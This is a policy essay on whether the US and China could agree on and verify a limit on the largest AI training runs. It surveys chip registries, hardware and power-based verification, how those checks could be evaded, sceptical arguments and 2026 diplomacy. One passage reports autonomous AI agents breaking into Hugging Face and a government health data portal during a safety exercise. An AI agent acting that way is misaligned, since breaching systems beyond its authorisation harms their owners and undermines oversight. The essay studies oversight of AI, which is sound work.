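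A Secure Chips Agreement would reinforce this, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear technology. It would begin with an identifier for every advanced chip and a registry of who owns it. It would then add records of each transfer, with random audits, followed by security features on the chips themselves. In the end, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulations. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with private companies. The project would start as a pilot, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

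The end state is a regime like the one for nuclear energy, which prevents misuse and shares the benefits. Belfield thinks getting there may take years or decades but that each step is moderate. Much of the plan depends on advanced chips staying scarce and a few cooperating countries controlling the supply, because access to chips persuades other countries to join. A country that could make its own advanced chips would have much less reason to accept inspection. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and says the proposals would be much less compelling if it did not.

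Belfield wrote in September 2024 that governments had already taken the first steps, citing, among other examples, an American executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield expects existing structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards, but the structures have to last long enough for that pressure to build.

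### Which steps have to wait for others

The firmest ordering in these plans comes from how the checks work, because governments have to locate chips before checks on their use can reassure anybody. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how governments could confirm that nobody is carrying out a large training run. They would locate the chips, set aside the facilities that are incapable of such a run, and check what the remaining ones are doing. For the last step, a data centre can account for the hours its chips have run, and inspectors can confirm that too few hours are left over for a violation. But if a country declares 100,000 chips and has another 20,000 that nobody has found, even accurate accounts for the declared chips would prove very little.

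The steps in Belfield's chip agreement have a similar order. Auditors can't trace a chip's transfers until it has an identifier, and nobody can limit exports to certified countries until an agency exists to certify them. In the draft treaty, the limits on training and on research have to start at about the same time, since better algorithms would weaken a limit on training alone.

Much of this work can proceed in parallel. Governments can register their own chips while engineers develop sensors and diplomats set up emergency channels, all without waiting for a treaty. Alignment research can also start at any time, although the draft treaty lists it under stage five. The rules can take effect before every country joins. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter or detect projects elsewhere.

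Governments can also build the ability to halt before they decide whether to use it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a scenario in which countries first develop an "off switch", the means to monitor and restrict AI, which could eventually lead to a halt. In Jensen's terms, this would give them an indirect diachronic ability to halt. Countries that disagree about whether a halt will ever be necessary could still agree to build the switch.

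Some plans are harder to combine. Scher and colleagues include both the United States and China from the first stage, whereas Belfield's joint project leaves agreements with adversaries until the end. A government could fund the same sensors under either plan, but it can't both treat China as a founding partner and postpone agreement with it until the allied project is complete.

The thresholds also differ. Belfield describes scrutiny of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only the few largest systems. The draft treaty bans training at a hundredth of that figure. Learning to supervise a few giant companies is progress, but it may not better prepare a government to find clusters of 16 chips in universities and small firms. Gates similarly argues that an early cut in emissions can come before a deeper one without making it possible.

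The least explained part of the plans is how one stage leads to the next. In the draft treaty, two governments exchange voluntary reports and then begin to negotiate a ban on the most advanced training. The reports might build the necessary trust, or each government might learn from them how far ahead the other is. The plan also gives no duration for the first three stages, though Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets chips spread and algorithms improve. They think their treaty would be technically sufficient if it started today, but it might no longer be sufficient if a careful sequence took ten years to reach it.

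Companies' proposals can have the same fault. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that OpenAI's 2026 framework for governing frontier AI "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Those obligations included severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports. A law can require a company to evaluate its model for severe risks next year, but that will achieve little if nobody has worked out how to do the evaluation.

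### How ready verification was in 2025

Two overviews examine methods governments could use to check compliance with an agreement. Scher and Thiergart reviewed the literature and consulted experts, then roughly estimated how feasible each method is and how long it would take to research and develop. They considered three tasks: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a model's test results are genuine. They assumed that governments strongly want an agreement and that a well-resourced state may try to cheat.

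Inspectors could start on the first task immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips could also reveal their location, for instance through how quickly they respond to servers in known places, but they would first need better protection against tampering.

The second task is harder. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. They would need a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A simpler method is to restrict how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, leaving enough for inference but too little for training alongside other groups. This requires only small changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need access to the building. Engineers could also attach a secure processor to each chip. Scher and Thiergart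 thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. That period starts when the work does, so any delay in funding would also delay the processor.

For the third task, Nvidia's chips already have a feature that can run agreed code on a model while keeping both the model and the test secret. This feature may not withstand an attack by a capable state. Even if it did, governments might confirm that a test result was genuine without knowing what it implied about how dangerous the model was, because the science of testing AI models is young.

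Scher and Thiergart conclude that the "vast majority" of the methods still need years of research and development. Yet they think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Inspectors with enough access can often do without advanced technology. For example, a government that lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centres does not need chips that report their own location. An agreement made before the technology is ready would therefore be more intrusive, but not necessarily impossible.

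In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) asked how different verification methods could support one another. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six "layers", each of which could in principle check compliance by itself if fully developed.

| Layer | How it works | What stands in the way |
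|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers, and older chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Technical, logistical and security problems, and for the strongest versions, redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use and similar signals, which inspectors compare with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and the need for separate trusted computers to analyse the results |
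| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own spies and surveillance | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

The last three rely on people and need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the first three until there is substantial progress on a list of open problems, including how to design tamper-proof enclosures, build computers that both sides can trust, and work out how much power a given task should use. They were able to outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, which is encouraging, but these outlines are still far from devices that have survived an attack by a determined government.

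The six layers may also be less independent than they look. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence all depend to some extent on the same people knowing about a secret project and revealing something, so a small, loyal staff might defeat all three, just as a fall in house prices could defeat both land taxes. Network taps and sensors fail for different reasons, so adding one of them could help more than adding another way of questioning employees.

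Baker and colleagues limit their study to rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The draft treaty starts monitoring just above 16 H100-equivalents, so it would need methods for much smaller clusters even if all six layers worked as planned. It would also need ways to check that scientists had given up forbidden research, some of which requires few chips. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence for this, and on the fact that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

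These methods also cannot determine what the rules should be. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might prove that a model stayed under the limit on operations without showing that it was safe. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so they set their limit low.

### What researchers added in 2026

By 2026 some researchers were working with real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. The data cover training, inference and work unrelated to AI, including training that took place during what was supposed to be inference. This addresses an open problem listed by Baker and colleagues, how to connect a physical signal with a particular kind of work. But the measurements covered only one type of chip,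 on equipment that the experimenter controlled. An inspected data centre would have thousands of chips, and a suspicious government would want proof that its rival had not interfered with the sensors.

Other work tries to reduce how much the two sides have to trust each other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. One link is easier to guard than thousands of chips. The paper describes AI verification as a new field, and researchers are still classifying its methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, is a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce agreements.

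The most practical proposal may be to start with export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and needs to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers checks such as inspecting data centres by video and measuring response delays to confirm a chip's location. Video inspections are relatively well established. Export authorities do not yet measure response delays but could do so with existing technology. These checks would help to enforce American law immediately and would test methods that a later international agreement could use.

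By the standard in Celeste's case, this is an attractive first step because it is useful even if no treaty follows. But it gives practice in only part of what a treaty would require. A seller that checks on its customers can refuse to supply them, whereas under a treaty each side also has to open its own data centres to inspection. It might also be harder to present the methods as neutral later if countries first see them used to enforce American sanctions.

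Physical inspection is the method closest to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable" and points to the IAEA, which combines visits with cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. The main limitation of inspection is labour, since inspectors can't be everywhere and see only what happens while they are there. The paper also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. These include short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Governments that wanted an agreement before the sensors and trusted computers were ready would therefore have to accept many more foreign inspectors in their data centres, with much closer access to the chips, than they might need ten years later.

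## Judging an AI regime whose political steps are missing

Inspectors need permission to enter a data centre, and several people who study AI policy doubt that the United States or China will give it. Some call a binding agreement on frontier AI close to impossible. Like our diplomat's remark about disarmament, this claim could mean that an agreement is impossible, that an attempt would probably fail, or only that the two governments don't want one.

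### Whether the two governments want a limit

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, argues that the political economy of AI makes binding coordination on many aspects of it "close to impossible". In its account, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Smaller powers want access to American or Chinese technology and worry that strict rules would slow their growth.

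The policy writer Anton Leicht takes a similar view in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He says many proposals treat the problem as one of coordination, as if a clever enough design would satisfy everybody. He thinks no large AI power has a real incentive to offer terms that the others could accept. Most of what Washington wants from other countries, such as military bases and intelligence, is unrelated to AI rules. Middle powers know less about AI than the governments they would like to restrain, and have little to bargain with.

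For a country like Switzerland, this reluctance is a soft constraint that makes a treaty very unlikely whatever Swiss diplomats do. But it doesn't show that the United States and China would fail if they both tried. Wilkinson and colleagues write that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for the two countries "at present", which describes an unwillingness that could change. Soviet history gives reason to doubt the stronger claim that China *cannot* accept outside access. In 1963 the Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year, but in 1987 it signed a treaty that let American inspectors into its missile bases.

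The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) adds, in the Hoover Institution working paper *Regulating AI Development*, that governments which did sign would not keep their word. He says that countries comply with agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and defect otherwise, and he cites the climate agreements made in Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, which achieved far less than they promised. He expects AI to be harder, because a government that held back would lose military strength as well as income. He also thinks a treaty would bind democracies, whose compliance outsiders can observe, more tightly than authoritarian states with secret research programmes.

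Koonin's argument is better evidence of low likelihood than a list of what governments currently want, because it draws on what they did after signing agreements. But he chooses mostly failures. The ozone treaties restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive, and Belfield's chip agreement would use access to chips in the same way. Koonin also says that nuclear non-proliferation worked where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. His argument therefore counts heavily against an agreement that relies on goodwill, but less against one that makes defection less attractive.

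Some people also think he misjudges the two countries' interests. Koonin reports that the historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the same institution, thinks the superpowers' race is dangerous enough to justify a rapid détente built on AI arms control. If Ferguson is right, each government has a selfish reason to accept a limit, as long as it can be confident the other is complying.

### Whether anyone could check

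Koonin doubts that it could. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and weigh uranium, and nuclear explosions cause detectable tremors. But people can copy an AI model in seconds, buy chips commercially and read the main training methods in published papers. Koonin ranks nuclear weapons as the easiest to detect and AI as the hardest. He puts biological weapons in the middle because companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. He says that, from outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks just like running a weather forecast.

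He calls this one of three "hard constraints" on AI governance, but he uses the term more loosely than philosophers do, because he says these constraints don't make governance impossible. His argument about small projects comes close to the philosophers' stricter sense, because no foreseeable inspectorate could watch everyone with "a credit card and a cloud account".

A limit on only the *largest* training runs would be easier to verify. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, a developer would need 100,000 H100 chips to perform 10²⁷ operations in 117 days, along with buildings, cooling and a power supply. That much equipment would not fit in a home. Koonin is right that a large data centre for advertising resembles one for training, but inspectors inside the building could measure power use and check samples of the work. For the largest runs, he has therefore identified an engineering problem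 that researchers have only partly solved.

Leicht accepts that researchers have made progress on checks that are technically possible, but thinks the checks also have to be above suspicion "in a highly paranoid international environment". A sensor could work perfectly and still fail to reassure a government that believes its rival has tampered with it. Human inspectors could replace the sensors, but they need closer access, which Wilkinson and colleagues say China will not give.

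### Whether a limit would last

Koonin's last argument is that limits on AI would be politically unstable. Few people miss the nuclear weapons their country never built, but limits on AI might delay better cancer diagnosis, new medicines and higher crop yields. Doctors, farmers and teachers would be among the opponents, and he thinks no administration could resist them indefinitely, whatever agreements it had signed.

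The strength of this argument depends on what the agreement restricts. Weather forecasting and the analysis of medical scans mostly use specialised systems far smaller than frontier models, so a high limit would not affect them. Even MIRI's much lower limit would let people keep using existing models. Patients might still lose treatments that only a larger model would have helped to find, but voters rarely protest over losses they cannot identify. Companies that had planned larger models, however, would know exactly what they had lost. Koonin has good reason to expect growing pressure on a limit, but he offers no evidence about how soon that pressure would succeed, and a transitional limit may need to last only ten or twenty years.

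Leicht thinks an agreement could fail before anyone signed it, because AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer markets. Once AI became prominent, governments started to see the Act as economic and security policy. Ministers and heads of government then took over from officials and reopened compromises the officials had already made. Leicht expects the same to happen to a treaty each time a government notices a new effect of AI.

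Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one-in-four chance that one of the governments changes its mind about what the agreement is for. A one-year negotiation then has a 75% chance of finishing before this happens, and a five-year negotiation only 24%. This argument is about likelihood, and it favours short texts on narrow subjects. Proponents can reply that the AI Act did become law, and that MIRI's draft lets a technical body revise the thresholds. Revising them would help if governments wanted a different number, but it would not help much if one government had stopped worrying about superintelligence and started worrying about jobs.

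### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only when the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore. In a crisis, leaders have to decide quickly, opponents find it harder to block action, and coordination starts to look like a solution. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks. Leicht likewise expects governments to react to events. He mentions the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the great powers signed once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

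Chernobyl suggests that a crisis can produce some agreements quickly. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents, but a broader convention on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet the members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and did so without the United States. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to Covid as a cautionary tale and concede that crises have not reliably produced *good* governance.

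A plan to wait for a crisis has the defect that Guillery identifies in the case of Ella's boulder, because its success would depend on an event the planner doesn't control. The crisis would also have to be alarming enough to change minds but mild enough to leave governments time to act. MIRI's researchers think the first superintelligence would probably be fatal, so they can hardly count on such a crisis.

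But governments can prepare for a crisis now, and the sceptics ask for much the same preparations as the people they criticise. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend draft treaties that governments could adopt at short notice, ways to shut down dangerous models, and more investment in monitoring hardware. They find that responses to crises work best when the institutions and equipment already exist. Leicht wants narrow proposals "in the drawer", written so that tired politicians at a 2 a.m. meeting can adopt one part without the rest. He fears a repeat of the Treaty of Versailles, whose drafters pushed expert advice aside. An off switch of the kind MIRI proposes would fit both sets of recommendations.

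Events in 2026 offered a modest test of whether a crisis leads governments to agree. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents. The incidents may explain why the two governments added the channel, but they don't explain why the governments started talking, because the South China Morning Post had already reported in May, two months before the break-in, that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI.

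### What governments and companies had done by late 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. Citing a Chinese commerce ministry statement, Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that they held a first session in September and agreed to hold another before the end of November.

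The United States and China announced the result in nearly identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both texts. Both say that the countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents, though the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither text mentions limits, inspections or chips. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China's foreign ministry said the country also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

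In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He had earlier suggested that they might discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

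Even the warning channel has prerequisites. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to pass on. By mid-November the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations would allow.

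Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That went further than McGuire's remark might have suggested, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

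Trump's position is hard to read. He told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But in the same week, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before he met Xi, his administration tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The new rule may help American officials learn where chips are and who uses them, information that a treaty would require, but it also makes the Chinese government less likely to trust them with it.

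American rules for AI companies remain largely voluntary. Koonin describes an executive order of June 2026 that invites companies to share models with federal evaluators and expressly bars any reading that would allow compulsory licences. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

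Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed something more ambitious two weeks earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants AI companies to admit independent evaluators and then coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and he wants governments to cooperate globally. A company can admit evaluators on its own. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Coordinating the pace is harder, because competition law may forbid rival companies from agreeing to slow down unless a government permits it.

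Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers who sell in the EU have to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can therefore demand information that would be needed to enforce a training limit, but the Act sets no such limit and does not cover Chinese or American models that nobody offers in the EU.

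### Reachable but too late

All this might begin a route to a binding limit and still be too slow. A limit on training is meant to take effect before anyone builds a system that nobody can control. If someone builds such a system in 2029, a treaty that comes into force in 2031 will not have prevented it, even if the treaty was feasible.

Forecasters disagree widely about how much time there is. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming it arrives this century (*Experts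 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

These are forecasts of different events, since a model that designs its successor might still be poor at many jobs. Neither event is exactly the one that a training limit has to precede. But planning around Clark's date leaves about two years, while the experts' median leaves more than twenty. Both forecasts are open to doubt, because Clark works for a company that sells the technology and the institute has said that recent results on AI tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

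A planner doesn't have to choose one date. Even if Clark is right, there is a 40% chance that 2028 will end without the event he describes, so a treaty that came into force in 2029 might still be in time. Someone who trusts the long forecast still can't safely put the work off, because delay also makes a limit harder to enforce. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in five years. Inspectors who now need to find clusters of 100,000 H100s would then have to find clusters of about 400. Koonin's argument about verification, which is weak against a limit on today's largest runs, would become much stronger.

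China may also come to need American chips less, which would weaken the main inducement in Belfield's plan. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they could legally import because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was still many years behind.

### Assessing a limit on the largest training runs

This section judges a regime in which the United States and China agree that nobody in either country may train a model with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, and each can check the other's data centres. The procedure for judging it combines ideas from the earlier sections. None of the philosophers who supplied those ideas proposed the whole procedure or applied it to AI.

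We first have to specify the agent and the dates. We assume that the agent is the US government, starting in January 2027, and that the limit must take effect by the end of 2031 and then last five years. China's choices and those of the president who takes office in January 2029 are part of the circumstances the US government faces.

The limit has at least these prerequisites:

| Step | Ability of the US government | Time needed | Illustrative chance, if earlier steps succeed |
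|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries make companies report large training runs | Direct diachronic, for its own law | 1 year | 0.6–0.9 |
| Both compile a register of large clusters | Indirect diachronic | 1 year | 0.6–0.9 |
| Both accept a method of checking | Indirect diachronic | 3 years, alongside the other steps | 0.3–0.7 |
| The limit takes effect | Indirect diachronic | 2.5 years | 0.1–0.5 |
| The limit lasts five years | Indirect diachronic | 5 years | 0.4–0.8 |

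Congress already knows how to pass a reporting law, so the first step requires time and votes but no new ability. Officials cannot compile a reliable register until they have the legal power to demand the information. The register also has to include chips that owners want to hide. If Scher and colleagues are right that smugglers have taken at least 100,000 H100s into China, those chips alone, gathered in one place, could perform a forbidden run in four months.

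The US government could send human inspectors to carry out the checks almost at once if China admitted them, but it would have to wait for less intrusive equipment. The limit requires China's consent, so the US government can bring it about only if it can do something that would lead China to agree. The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views, so it doesn't yet give the two governments a way to make decisions together.

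None of these steps is logically or physically impossible, but hard constraints still limit what particular people can do at a given time. A president cannot prevent a successor from leaving the agreement, and inspectors cannot use a device that does not exist yet.

The ranges in the table are invented, and readers can substitute their own. Multiplying the low figures gives a chance of about 0.4%, and multiplying the high ones gives about 23%. The largest disagreement is over whether the limit would take effect once the preparations were complete. The lower figure for this step is based on McGuire's pessimism and Koonin's argument about self-interest. The higher one is based on the possibility that the dialogue deepens, or that a crisis of the kind Wilkinson and colleagues describe changes what the two governments want.

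These chances assume that the US government tries, and its statements in 2026 give little sign that it will. If the chance of it trying were one in four, the range would fall to between 0.1% and 6%. A new president might be more willing. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But a government that began in 2029 would have three years left instead of five.

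The timetable is tight even with an early start. The reporting laws, the register and the negotiations take four and a half years in sequence, so the limit comes into force in mid-2031. The two and a half years allowed for negotiation are close to what governments needed for the Montreal Protocol and the comprehensive test ban. A delay of more than six months in any of these steps would push the limit past the deadline.

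If the deadline were the end of 2028, this route would be impossible. The two leaders might instead declare a limit and exchange inspectors immediately, with incomplete registers and no new equipment. The timetable does not rule that out, so a critic has not shown that a limit by 2028 is infeasible. But the two sides would have to give each other the closest access when they had the least reason to trust each other, and they seem unlikely to agree to that without a severe shock.

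Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone with short timelines gives a limit in mid-2031 a 20% chance of coming in time, and someone with long timelines gives it a 90% chance.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that mid-2031 is in time | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that the limit arrives in time and lasts, low estimate | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Chance that the limit arrives in time and lasts, high estimate | 5% | 20% |

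If we call the regime feasible when this chance is at least 10%, it is infeasible by this route under short timelines, because even the high estimate is below 10%. Under long timelines the estimates fall on both sides of 10%, so we can't tell from them whether the regime is feasible. Two people could agree about chips, China and Congress and still reach different verdicts because they disagree about how fast AI is improving.

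The speed of AI progress and the success of the negotiations are probably related, but the multiplication treats them as unrelated. Faster progress leaves less time to negotiate, but it also produces the incidents most likely to frighten governments into acting, so the figure for short timelines may be somewhat too low.

A low overall chance of success counts more against some steps than others. A staffed warning channel would be useful even if the two countries never agreed on anything else, since either might need to explain that an attack on a hospital's computers was an accident. A reporting law would support the channel and give the American government information about what its own companies are doing. Both steps are easy to reverse. The register would help to enforce export controls, but a list of every large data centre would also be valuable to saboteurs, and if a spy obtained it,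 the leak could not be undone. Research on sensors is cheap compared with a data centre, though most of its value depends on an agreement.

The training limit is the step that neither government should want to take alone. A country that stopped at 10²⁷ FLOP while its rival continued might lose its lead and gain very little safety. Each government therefore has reason to make its limit conditional on the other's compliance, but this risk doesn't justify postponing the earlier steps.

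The two governments could also test inspection somewhere harmless. Each might choose a data centre that runs weather forecasts and let the other's inspectors spend a week there, while engineers secretly trained a small language model on some of the machines. If the inspectors found it, both governments would have some evidence against Koonin's claim that nobody can tell the two kinds of work apart. If they missed it, the governments would know they needed better instruments before signing anything.
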